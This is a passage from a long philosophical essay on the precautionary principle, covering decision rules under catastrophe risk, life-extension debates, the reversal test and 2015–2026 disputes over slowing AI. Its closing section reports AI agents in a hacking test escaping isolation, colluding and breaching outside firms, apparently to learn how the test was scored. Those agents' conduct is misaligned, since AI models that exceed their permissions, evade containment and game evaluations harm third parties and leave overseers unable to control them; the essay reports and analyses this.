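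The assumption of trade-offs is more open to attack. The Archimedes condition requires that a better chance of ordinary benefits can sometimes make up for a higher chance of catastrophe, and many people support a precautionary principle because they deny this. They never accepted the condition, so they do not contradict themselves by rejecting it. Boyer-Kassem also doubts that all values can be traded off against each other. If it is unfair to balance an economic gain in one region against deaths in another, a theory of choice should not assume that people can make that trade. Peterson concedes that the condition conflicts with the intuition behind precaution but suggests extending the theorem to values with no common scale, which Boyer-Kassem doubts is possible.

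Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, then did so. He does not ask anyone to rank the options, only to say which are acceptable in a given choice. Two options may both be acceptable because they are equally good, or because nobody can compare them, as when one would save a few lives and the other a forest. Stewart also allows for pairs of events whose likelihoods nobody can compare. The contradiction needs only two assumptions:

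- An option is unacceptable if it has a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe than the alternative, provided that neither chance is negligible and neither catastrophe is preferable to the other.
- In at least one such choice, the more dangerous option is acceptable.

These assumptions plainly contradict each other, so the theorem is hard to avoid but also much less surprising. It shows that nobody can refuse every trade-off of this kind and also accept one. The conflict doesn't depend on total order or dominance, and it remains even if likelihoods are incomplete or values are incomparable.

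A person who never accepts a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe, whatever the benefit, is consistent, so Peterson's theorem does not show that precaution is incoherent. But few people would want to follow this rule. Stefánsson observes that most people support research on artificial intelligence, despite warnings that it could end in catastrophe, because they expect benefits such as safer roads and better medical diagnoses. Anyone who follows the strict rule and believes the warnings must oppose the research, even if the benefits turn out to be a hundred times larger. Most defenders of precaution want to allow some trade-offs, so they can't treat Precaution as a rule without exceptions.

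The theorem also does not affect the Rio Declaration, which doesn't rank options, or rules about who must supply evidence. In *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, Peterson (2007) himself keeps the principle as a rule for belief. His example is a London drug trial in March 2006, in which six healthy volunteers received a new antibody, TGN1412, at almost the same time and all became critically ill. Peterson thinks a precautionary rule for action would forbid most clinical trials. But if the organisers had presumed the drug dangerous until they knew more, they could have treated one volunteer at a time. That would have been wise, but it doesn't require a special rule for belief, because a short wait between volunteers is such a small inconvenience that even a small chance of harm justifies it.

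### The catastrophe principle and Pascal's wager

Peterson sets aside negligible risks. In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson examined a version that includes them, which he called the catastrophe principle. Under it, if an activity might lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely, people must take steps to prevent it.

Manson argued that this principle defeats itself, because the remedy might also lead to a catastrophe. A treaty to end the use of fossil fuels, for example, might ruin some economies, and the resulting conflicts might end in nuclear war. The principle then forbids both burning the fuels and signing the treaty. Sunstein similarly objected that strong precaution forbids every option, but his argument needed some evidence that the remedy was dangerous, while Manson's needs only a scenario that nobody can rule out.

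He compared the principle to Blaise Pascal's argument that anyone who gives God's existence any chance should try to believe, because the possible reward is infinite. Critics reply that another possible god might give an infinite reward only to unbelievers. The government's choice has the same structure if the catastrophe is infinitely bad. Permission then has an expected value of minus infinity for any *p* above zero, but so does the ban for any *q* above zero, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer either.

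The government could choose the option less likely to end in catastrophe. This works well if it has some evidence about both probabilities. But for remote possibilities, such as a climate treaty leading to nuclear war, it may have no idea which probability is larger.

Many defenders of precaution therefore consider only scenarios that meet a minimum standard of plausibility. In Steel's formulation, which Boyer-Kassem uses, precaution applies only if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which an activity could lead to catastrophe. UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science asks for grounds that are "plausible or tenable", according to *The Precautionary Principle in the Context of Mobile Phone and Base Station Radiofrequency Exposures*. The case against mirror bacteria would probably pass such a test, but the claim that Golden Rice could cause worldwide ruin probably would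 not.

Requiring a plausible mechanism of harm answers Manson's objection if regulators apply the requirement equally to the technology and to the remedy, but it will miss some real hazards. Companies began selling CFCs around 1930, and chemists did not describe how they could destroy ozone until 1974. For more than forty years, a regulator who demanded a plausible mechanism would have had no reason to act. So defenders of precaution can't rely on this requirement and also claim that their principle protects people from dangers nobody has thought of.

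Someone also has to decide how plausible a scenario must be to count. A company will want strict standards for the dangers of its product and loose ones for the dangers of a ban, while its opponents will want the reverse. Scientists can judge how well the evidence supports a mechanism, but they have no special authority on how much support to require, because that depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed hazard. It seems fairest for elected officials to set the standard before a dispute begins, and for scientists without a stake in the outcome to apply it.

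### Three repairs

Gardiner would use maximin only when the probabilities are unreliable, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes and further gains matter little. These conditions come from John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people designing a society without knowing their own place in it would use maximin.

The government might care little about the gain of 100 in the opening example if it consists of slightly cheaper cosmetics, but it should care a great deal if the gain is 100 lives. Officials may also care little about a gain because it would go to other people. When all the conditions hold, Gardiner's rule avoids Peterson's contradiction, because people who don't value the extra gain have no reason to accept more danger for it. But most disputes about technology don't meet all the conditions.

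Daniel Steel and Paul Bartha propose a lexicographic rule. As Stewart describes it, the rule puts avoiding catastrophe first and maximising expected value second. Under the strict form of the rule, the government would choose the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe and use expected value only to break ties.

This rule can decide between two dangerous options if the government knows which is more dangerous. If *p* is 0.5 per cent and *q* is 0.4 per cent, the government bans the technology, even though the expected value is about 50 with permission and about −50 with a ban. It would also ban the technology if the difference were one in a trillion or the possible gain were 5,000. The government could treat small differences as ties, but a chain like Stefánsson's six licences could then give it circular preferences.

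Stewart, drawing on the philosopher Isaac Levi, describes a rule that reverses the order. The government starts with every probability that the evidence leaves open. It keeps only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one of them. It then chooses the option whose lowest expected value under those probabilities is highest.

Suppose *p* could be anything from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Permission is better at the low end and the ban is better at the high end, so neither option is ruled out. At worst, permission is worth −405 and the ban −10, so the government bans the technology. If the ban also has up to a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, it is worth about −110 at worst, which is still better than −405.

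The table shows what each rule recommends in the opening example.

| Rule | *p* is 0.5%, ban is safe | *p* is 0.1–5%, ban is safe | *p* is 0.1–5%, *q* is 0–1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Permit | Needs one figure for *p* | Needs one figure each for *p* and *q* |
| Maximin | Ban | Ban | Tie |
| Gardiner | Does not apply | Ban, if the gain matters little | Does not apply |
| Steel and Bartha (strict form) | Ban | Ban | Ban if *p* is larger than *q* |
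| Stewart | Permit | Ban | Ban |

Stewart's rule looks the most useful. It is cautious when the evidence is poor, and it becomes the ordinary expected-value rule when the probabilities are known. It avoids Peterson's contradiction by sometimes allowing the more dangerous option. But in this example, if the ban is safe, the government will impose it whenever the range for *p* extends above 1.09 per cent. One pessimistic forecast could extend the range that far, so the government also has to decide which forecasts to take seriously.

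### The five charges

Peterson helped to defend the precautionary principle before he attacked it. In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) answered critics who said that it is vague, is absolutist, rests on a value judgement, increases risk-taking and marginalises science. Incoherence was not one of the five charges, so Peterson could later argue that the principle is incoherent without retracting his defence.

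Sandin and colleagues replied to the charge of vagueness by arguing that the principle can be made precise and that rival rules are often just as vague. Peterson later complained that its advocates seldom commit to an exact version, and argued that the principle is empty until they agree on one. The complaint is fair, but they don't all have to agree, since a government can write a precise rule for pesticides even if philosophers disagree about the general principle.

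Critics call the principle absolutist, saying that it forbids everything because anything might do harm. This objection applies to the catastrophe principle, but not to a version that requires some evidence of danger and allows measures short of a ban. The strict form of the lexicographic rule is absolutist in another way, because no benefit can make up for even a slightly higher chance of catastrophe.

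Like every rule for making decisions, the principle rests on a value judgement about which mistakes are worse. A regulator who leaves a chemical on sale until someone proves it harmful has also made such a judgement. A proportionality test already addresses increased risk-taking by requiring officials to look for new dangers such as Germany's coal smoke.

The last charge is that precaution marginalises science by letting officials act before the evidence is complete. Sandin and colleagues answered that officials still need scientists to identify threats and assess the evidence. The principle lowers the standard of evidence for taking action, but not for accepting a scientific claim. A toxicologist can therefore doubt that a chemical causes cancer and still support restricting it while tests continue. The charge would be justified against a ban that stopped those tests, as the Philippine court's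 original freeze on engineered crops would have done.

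## Whether known harms should count for more than hypothetical ones

Even a government with a consistent rule of precaution must decide how to weigh a death happening now against one that may never happen. Philosophers argued about this early on in a dispute over medicine to slow ageing and extend life. About 60 million people die each year, roughly two-thirds of them from age-related conditions.

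### Medicine against ageing

In 2002 the philosopher Walter Glannon gave an evolutionary reason for caution about extending life. Natural selection tends to remove mutations that cause harm before people have children, but has little effect on those that cause harm later. Glannon feared that genetically altering the mechanisms of ageing could, over many generations, cause harmful mutations to take effect earlier in life, so that people in the distant future would fall ill and die younger. He thought this harm would outweigh the benefits of a substantially longer life, though perhaps not those of a moderately longer one.

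Glannon argued in *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives* (2002) that a much longer life would be undesirable because it would severely weaken the links between a person's memories and plans. But a woman of 80 may have little in common with the girl she was at ten, and people don't think this makes her long life undesirable.

Harris and Holm (2002), in *Extending Human Lifespan and the Precautionary Paradox*, answered the evolutionary argument with the example of sickle cell disease. One copy of the sickle cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause the disease. They took Glannon to be advising against removing the gene, and replied that thousands of people would die of sickle cell disease during the pause he wanted. Like Sunstein, they concluded that the precautionary principle forbids the remedy it prescribes, which they called "the paradox of precaution". In late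 2023 British and American regulators approved a treatment that avoids this choice by editing a patient's blood stem cells while leaving the genes he passes on unchanged.

Harris and Holm also noticed that Glannon began by saying what "might" happen to future generations and ended by saying what "would" happen. His conclusion also depends on pessimism about future medicine, since doctors might learn to treat the new mutations within ten generations, or about 250 years.

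Defenders of precaution replied that Harris and Holm had attacked only a strong version of the precautionary principle. Harris and Holm called their version "fairly weak", but it required measures to prevent any possible harm, however unlikely, and it dropped Rio's condition that measures be cost-effective. They argued that such a rule would forbid field trials of a new crop, then the laboratory experiments before them, and so on back to the first idea. A rule that applies only to serious harms avoids this regress, because a laboratory experiment puts much less at risk than a product on general sale. Glannon had not mentioned the precautionary principle.

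The reply saves the weaker versions, though its supporters concede that the paradox defeats a rule that always demands strong evidence of safety. The reply doesn't settle how much the deaths during a pause should count. In *Precautionary Principle, Red in Tooth and Claw* (Cato Unbound, 2007), Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to end ageing, accused the ethicist Daniel Callahan of being illogical for agreeing that science had done more good than harm while wanting strict precaution about what it did next. But someone can accept that science has a good record and still doubt a particular project.

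The benefit in this dispute was as speculative as the harm. Rapamycin, a drug for transplant patients, makes mice live longer, but no trial has shown that any drug can lengthen human lives by slowing ageing. Deaths from ageing are a known harm, but nobody knows how many a pause in 2002 would have caused.

### One patient with two harms

Glannon's opponents were defending people who are old now, while he was defending their distant descendants, so their dispute mixes the question of how much certainty should count with the question of what is fair to different people. To separate the two, suppose one patient faces both harms. Her disease has a 20 per cent chance of killing her within a year. A new drug would cure it, but a few chemists suspect that it could cause fatal damage of a kind nobody has seen. If a reason for giving the known harm more weight doesn't apply to her, it depends on who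 bears the harm.

The usual reason for counting known harms more than hypothetical ones is that the evidence for them is better. This matters to a patient considering a new drug as much as to a government. Doctors have watched thousands of people with her disease, while chemists are guessing at the drug's risks. If they guess that it has a 10 per cent chance of killing her, she should ask how often such guesses have proved right and adjust the figure. Suppose she lowers it to 3 per cent. That figure already allows for the weak evidence, so if she discounts the harm again because it is hypothetical, she counts the same weakness twice.

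A second reason is that the victims of known harms are often identifiable. Many people would rather save one trapped miner from certain death than remove a 0.2 per cent risk of death from each of 1,000 strangers, although removing the risk would save two lives on average. Some philosophers defend this preference by arguing that no single stranger has as strong a claim to help as the miner. The argument doesn't apply to the patient, since she is the possible victim either way. It also doesn't always favour treating the known harm, because the people who die waiting for a new drug often can't be identified.

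People can also imagine an unlimited number of harms. If a patient thinks of 1,000 ways a drug might kill her and gives each an independent chance of 1 in 10,000, her total risk comes to almost 10 per cent. She should first estimate how often new drugs of this type kill people in unexpected ways, and then divide that risk among the ways she has imagined. Harris and Holm think precaution appeals to people partly because they confuse what is logically possible, such as a pig flying, with what could really happen. People can imagine unlimited benefits too, so a patient who ignores far-fetched dangers should also ignore far-fetched cures.

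### Unknown probabilities

People often prefer a known probability to an unknown one, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion. The American analyst Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player bets on a colour, draws one ball, and wins $100 if the ball is that colour.

| Bet | Winning colours | Winning balls |
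|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 30 |
| B | Black | 0 to 60 |
| C | Red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| D | Black or yellow | 60 |

Most people choose A over B, and D over C. Someone who prefers A because he thinks red is more likely than black must believe that the urn contains fewer than 30 black balls. But yellow wins in both C and D, so he should prefer D only if he believes there are more than 30 black balls. No single estimate of the number of black balls fits both choices. He is avoiding the bets with unknown odds, and he would pay to do so.

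Some people use ambiguity aversion to argue for dealing with known harms first. If a health ministry is choosing between a vaccine that prevents a known number of deaths and a defence against a danger of unknown probability, ambiguity aversion favours the vaccine. But an ambiguity-averse patient whose disease has a one in three chance of killing her would refuse a drug whose chance of killing her could be anything from zero to two in three. Ambiguity aversion therefore gives known harms more weight when people are choosing which harm to prevent, but less when they are choosing which danger to face.

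Philosophers disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is rational. It is reasonable within limits under Stewart's rule, which ranks options by their worst expected value across a range of probabilities. Experiments suggest that the aversion is unstable, because people mind unknown odds less, and sometimes prefer them, when the possible outcomes are losses.

### Reasons to fear the new harm more

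Many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients, even though refusing lets the five die. On this view, a government that licenses a deadly drug does something worse than one that withholds a life-saving drug.

The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a vaccine that would protect a child from a deadly disease but might itself kill the child. Many would refuse it unless it was much less likely to kill the child than the disease was. Since the same child bears both risks, refusing the vaccine when it is the smaller risk only makes the child more likely to die. Similarly, if a patient understands a drug and wants it, her doctor has little reason to treat a death from the drug as worse than a death from the disease.

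The distinction between causing harm and allowing it matters more when different people bear the harms. The distant descendants Glannon discusses can't agree to a risk that people take now for their own benefit. Even then, the distinction gives only limited support to a ban, because a regulator who bans a drug is also acting, like someone who holds back a lifeguard.

People have also adapted to old harms. The patient's doctors know how her disease develops and how to ease its symptoms, but would not know how to treat damage they had never seen. This is a good reason to expect new damage to be worse than familiar damage of the same kind. But if the estimate of deaths already assumes that doctors have no treatment, a regulator who gives those deaths extra weight counts the lack of treatment twice, which is the same mistake as discounting weak evidence twice.

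Some new harms can't be undone. Harris and Holm distinguish these irreversible harms from irremediable ones, which can't be made up for. Someone who blocks a neighbour's driveway can't give back the lost morning, but can make up for it by paying for a taxi. The patient's death would be irremediable whether the drug or the disease caused it. But she can't undo having taken the drug, so the value of waiting is a reason to refuse it for now, provided she is likely to live until researchers know more.

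Harm that cannot be remedied is a stronger reason for caution when it could affect everyone. Nobody would be left to recover from human extinction, which is why Taleb and his co-authors treat ruin differently from other losses.

### The reversal test

People may reject a new technology out of status quo bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of those with reliable service wanted to keep it, and only 6 per cent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service. Of the customers who already had the less reliable service, 58 per cent wanted to keep it, and only 6 per cent wanted the reliable one.

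The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase something, they should consider whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If they think both changes would be bad, they have to explain why the present level is best. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Suppose people stay healthy until 75 on average, and a safe drug would extend that to 85. A critic objects that they would become bored and keep younger people out of good jobs. If the critic doesn't think it would be better for their health to fail at 65, he must explain why 75 happens to be the right age. American life expectancy rose by about 30 years during the twentieth century, and a critic in 1900 could have defended the shorter lives of that time in the same way.

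The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, came close to applying the test to its own position. In *Beyond Therapy*, it listed problems with much longer lives and then asked whether life was already too long. It said it did not want shorter lives and did not consider the present length ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the Council then dropped the subject without explaining why longer lives would be bad.

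They also propose a double reversal test. Suppose pollution is about to cut ten years from healthy life, and everyone takes the drug to make up for it. Years later the pollution clears, and people can expect to stay healthy until 85. Should they start smoking to get back to 75? Anyone who finds this absurd has some reason to approve of the drug even without the pollution. The test accounts for the difficulty of adjusting to longer lives, because people would face it when the pollution cleared.

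A critic can have a good answer to the first test, because some changes are more trouble to make than they are worth. If everyone became four inches taller, they would need new clothes and doorways and gain little. Longer lives would also require changes, such as later pensions, but most of the adjustment would be temporary, while the benefit would last.

Evolution has probably already brought some traits to a good level. Heart size is an example, since a much larger or smaller heart would serve the body badly. This reasoning works less well for lifespan, because evolution favours traits that lead to more descendants, and these need not include a long and healthy old age. Harris and Holm object on related grounds to UNESCO's wish to preserve the human genome, arguing that evolution produced that genome by changing earlier ones and will go on changing it.

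The third answer is risk. Suppose ten more healthy years are worth 10 units to society, but the drug has a 2 per cent chance of doing 1,000 units of damage instead. On average, the drug is worth 9.8 − 20, or about −10. Losing ten healthy years would also be worth −10. Someone with these estimates can oppose both changes without bias, although they need evidence for the 2 per cent. Glannon's evolutionary worry is an answer of this kind, but he gave no figure.

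The test is also weaker against Glannon because he mainly opposed a large extension. Bostrom and Ord accept that it is less conclusive about large changes, since a wide range is more likely to contain the best level. It is even less useful for judging mirror bacteria, because they don't exist and so there is no current amount to increase or decrease slightly.

Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test applies to fewer cases than its inventors thought, and that opponents of enhancement have another way to meet its burden of proof. The philosopher Jacob Nebel goes further, arguing that some status quo bias is rational. If people have reason to preserve valuable things because they already exist, they can reasonably refuse to replace an old cathedral with a slightly better one. This reasoning could justify keeping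 a language or a landscape, but it is much harder to apply to the age at which people fall ill.

### Whether standing still is safe

People may also prefer the present because they think it is safe. The physicist David Deutsch disputes this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that past civilisations were poor and ignorant, and that for them caution about innovation was like "expecting a blindfold to be useful when navigating dangerous waters". People who call for caution now, he says, assume that their own civilisation knows enough to be safe without further progress. Because a cautious person can't be sure of that, Deutsch concludes that the precautionary principle itself should favour innovation, which would always have helped in the past.

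Deutsch is right that stagnation can be deadly. Medieval Europeans could not stop the Black Death because they didn't know what caused it, and more caution would not have helped them find out. They needed better medicine, and the gunpowder weapons of the same century were no help against plague. Even if a civilisation is in danger without new technology, we need evidence that a particular technology would make it safer. The historical record is also less reassuring than Deutsch suggests. No invention before the twentieth century could have destroyed humanity, so past success is weak evidence about inventions that could.

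The online essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* criticises the assumption that if a technology stands still, society will too. Its main example is the coal that replaced nuclear power. The essay also argues that companies could keep automating jobs with existing systems even if AI progress halted. But it accepts that progress can be more dangerous than stasis, and treats each choice as a trade-off between risks. Its argument therefore shows only that the cautious option needs a risk estimate too.

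### Jonas's rule

Hans Jonas, who recommended the "heuristic of fear", came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He wanted people to pay more attention to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss, even when doom is no more likely.

His main reason was that the stakes differ. People can live without an improvement but can't recover from losing everything, and nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence. Evolution works in small steps, so life can survive its mistakes, whereas modern technology changes the whole world quickly and soon becomes hard to stop.

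Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas's remark that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He thought it would be very unjust to mock alarmists later because things had turned out well. In *The Heuristics of Fear*, he hoped that people would believe his warnings and so prevent them from coming true. A successful warning can look like a false alarm, but we can sometimes tell them apart. Chemists measured the damage that CFCs were doing to the ozone layer before governments phased the chemicals out. Biologists went ahead with recombinant DNA, and the epidemic they had feared never came.

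The best objection to Jonas is that the remedy can also lead to disaster, as Manson argued against the catastrophe principle. If one scientist warns that engineered viruses used to kill bacteria could start an epidemic, and another warns that without them ordinary infections will become untreatable, the rule gives no way to choose between them. It also assumes that people can do without the benefit, which is false for someone dying of an infection.

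Jonas partly anticipated this. He allowed leaders to take great risks to avert a great evil but not to achieve a great good, and he never allowed them to risk humanity's existence. His rule is therefore most convincing when a technology could plausibly end humanity and refusing it could not, as with mirror bacteria. It gives much less guidance on a drug that slows ageing. Glannon feared more disease at younger ages, which would be a grave harm but would not end humanity, and the drug would be more than a luxury for people who would die sooner without it.

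## Slowing AI development and the charge of Luddism, 2015 to 2026

Jonas argued that no one may gamble with humanity's existence, and some scientists and technology executives think the companies developing artificial intelligence are doing so. They fear that people could not control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and that it might kill everyone. Critics have compared people with these fears to Luddites since at least 2015.

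### The Luddite Award

In the 2010s the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the Washington think tank behind the 2019 report against precaution in AI, gave an annual Luddite Award for the year's worst anti-technology ideas. When it listed the nominees for 2015, ITIF (2015) wrote that opponents of innovation were following "the infamous Ned Ludd", and treated him as a real leader. In January 2016 ITIF (2016) announced that "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" had won the public vote, with 27 per cent among ten nominees. The other nominees included states that had banned red-light cameras and campaigners against autonomous weapons.

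ITIF was thinking mainly of Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. But its president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither man was personally a Luddite, and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk. He complained that they had given "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse in other people. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* objects that not all innovation is good. It also notes that the previous year's award went to states that stopped Musk's own company, Tesla, from selling its cars directly to customers.

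Atkinson warned that frightening the public would reduce support for AI research. This warning was also a forecast of harm, and it has not come true so far. By December 2026 the leading AI companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times article *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink*.

ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes a more careful case. It accepts precaution for nuclear power, where a mistake could be catastrophic, but argues that most innovations pose modest and reversible risks. So ITIF and Musk disagree less about how to treat a possible catastrophe than about whether AI could cause one. On that question, the report relies mostly on the opinions of two AI researchers. One of them, Max Versace, compared the chance of building Skynet, the murderous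 AI in the *Terminator* films, to the chance of accidentally building the space station out of Lego.

Several of the policies ITIF criticises are unrelated to catastrophic risk. Chicago lawmakers wanted to keep driverless cars off the streets because the cars were a "job killer", and an Indian minister opposed them for the same reason. These politicians resemble the historical Luddites much more than Hawking does.

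The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Slowing AI could well lead to deaths if AI speeds up medical research, much as slow approvals of heart drugs did. But a murderer means to kill, whereas an official who holds back a heart drug because he thinks it dangerous is trying to prevent deaths, even if he is badly wrong.

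In the Emotional AI white paper *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir found that some policymakers in the United States and Britain present precaution as "tantamount to luddism" to advance a libertarian agenda. They want officials to use the language of the precautionary principle openly, and they cite the European Union's draft AI law to show that precaution and innovation can coexist. The draft banned a few uses, such as subliminal manipulation that could cause harm, but left low-risk systems to voluntary codes of conduct.

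ITIF's award shows that some people do equate precaution with Luddism, but a history of two concepts can't show how common this is. The claim about a libertarian agenda is about motives, and claims about motives are also the weak point of most accusations of Luddism.

### Pauses, bans and pacing

The people accused of Luddism have asked for different things. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter, signed by Musk and thousands of others, asking for a pause. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for a worldwide ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A month later the Future of Life Institute published a short Statement on Superintelligence.

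Employees of AI companies then published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took up the phrase. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he asked the whole industry to slow down. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlined a law.

| Proposal | What would stop or slow | Until when |
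|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best | At least six months |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | All work that could lead to superintelligence, worldwide | No date |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and strong public support |
| Amodei | The rate at which the most capable models improve | Safety work has caught up |

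Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so they are not really appealing to precaution. Anyone who shares that estimate can support the ban on expected value alone. The ban would be severe, and they suggest that it include international monitoring of anyone who owns more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024.

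The Statement on Superintelligence is closer to a strong precautionary principle because it places the burden of proof on the developers. The broad scientific agreement it requires is a lower standard than certainty, but scientists may be unable to agree that a superintelligence is safe before anyone has built one. Golden Rice's developers faced a milder version of this problem.

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers had no good use for the time. The models of that year could not deceive people well or carry out long tasks, so studying them would have revealed little about dangerous ones. He argues that current models provide plenty of useful evidence, and that another year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

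He is probably right about laboratory research in 2023. But governments could also have used a pause, because they need time to write laws and train inspectors before businesses come to depend on a technology. American lawmakers were still drafting rules in December 2026.

The September essay proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, firms in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement that included China. Part 2 adds principles for American legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, independent tests and a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors.

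Anthropic also acted alone, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety, security and related work. A few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

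Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on improving later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls this far too little. If a dangerous level of capability is six generations away, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits add up to 12 weeks. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing to 50 when the driver needs to stop. He now changes the 50 to 85.

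Slower AI development at least makes it easier to stop in time once researchers see a danger. Whether that is enough depends on whether they will recognise a dangerous model before it is too late. Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks very small, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, complains that Amodei asserts that the risks can be made this small without arguing for it. People who want pacing and those who want a ban disagree mainly about this claim.

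The charge of Luddism fits Amodei badly. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years if all goes well, and he has named a belief that would make him stop. A six-week delay also gives up far less than a worldwide ban.

### Trump, Huang and the new Congress

President Trump rejected the September plan within days, saying that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that he then called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", as he had called climate change, and said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how personal he made the dispute.

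Trump's accusation differs from the charge of Luddism because he denies the danger. A critic who calls someone a Luddite can admit that the danger is possible and still argue that the benefits are worth it. If Trump is right, supporters of slowing AI are responding to a false alarm, even if they like technology.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, takes a more qualified view. Stanciuc's (2026) *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* reports his September speech at a software conference. According to TechRadar's *'We're going through a new industrial revolution'*, he called the choice between speed and safety false and told companies to run as fast as they can, but to pause if their product won't be safe. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that he also told CBS News that moving fast should not mean releasing unsafe products.

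Huang's position is closer to Amodei's than the headlines suggest, since Amodei doesn't want to halt progress either. They differ mainly over who decides when to pause. Huang would leave that to each company, while Amodei wants a law. One good reason for a law is that a company that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful rival.

On 29 September Trump, Amodei, Altman, Musk, Huang and other executives signed a voluntary accord under which companies would have internal and external auditors assess safety. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* cites a poll from that month in which 64 per cent of American adults said that AI was developing too quickly. In November the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues,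 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The new Congress will be able to pass a law from January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) suggests that some Republicans may help, but predicts a hard fight, because legislation moves much more slowly than AI and Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry.

### Whether the harm is still speculative

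When ITIF gave out its award, nobody had seen an AI system attack anyone on its own initiative. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not recognise its agents' part in it until 20 July.

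Amodei writes that some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, but that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

Cyberattacks that an AI system carries out without instructions are therefore no longer a speculative harm, and companies that know how many tests they have run could begin to estimate how often such attacks occur. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can get past the barriers around them and cooperate in ways their developer did not intend, and that the developer may take a week to notice.

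Extinction is still speculative. An incident like this could cause it only if the agents kept control despite everything people did to stop them, and could do damage from which nobody could recover. Nothing disclosed in 2026 comes near that. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is an informed guess about what could happen next, and even such an attack would fall far short of killing everyone.

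People also disagree about what went wrong. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions two explanations, an uncontrollable technology and ordinary negligence, and says the difference is irrelevant for his purposes. The difference does matter for choosing a remedy. If companies were careless, better security could solve most of the problem, but if training itself produces agents that ignore restrictions, more capable models could be more dangerous even in a well-run company.

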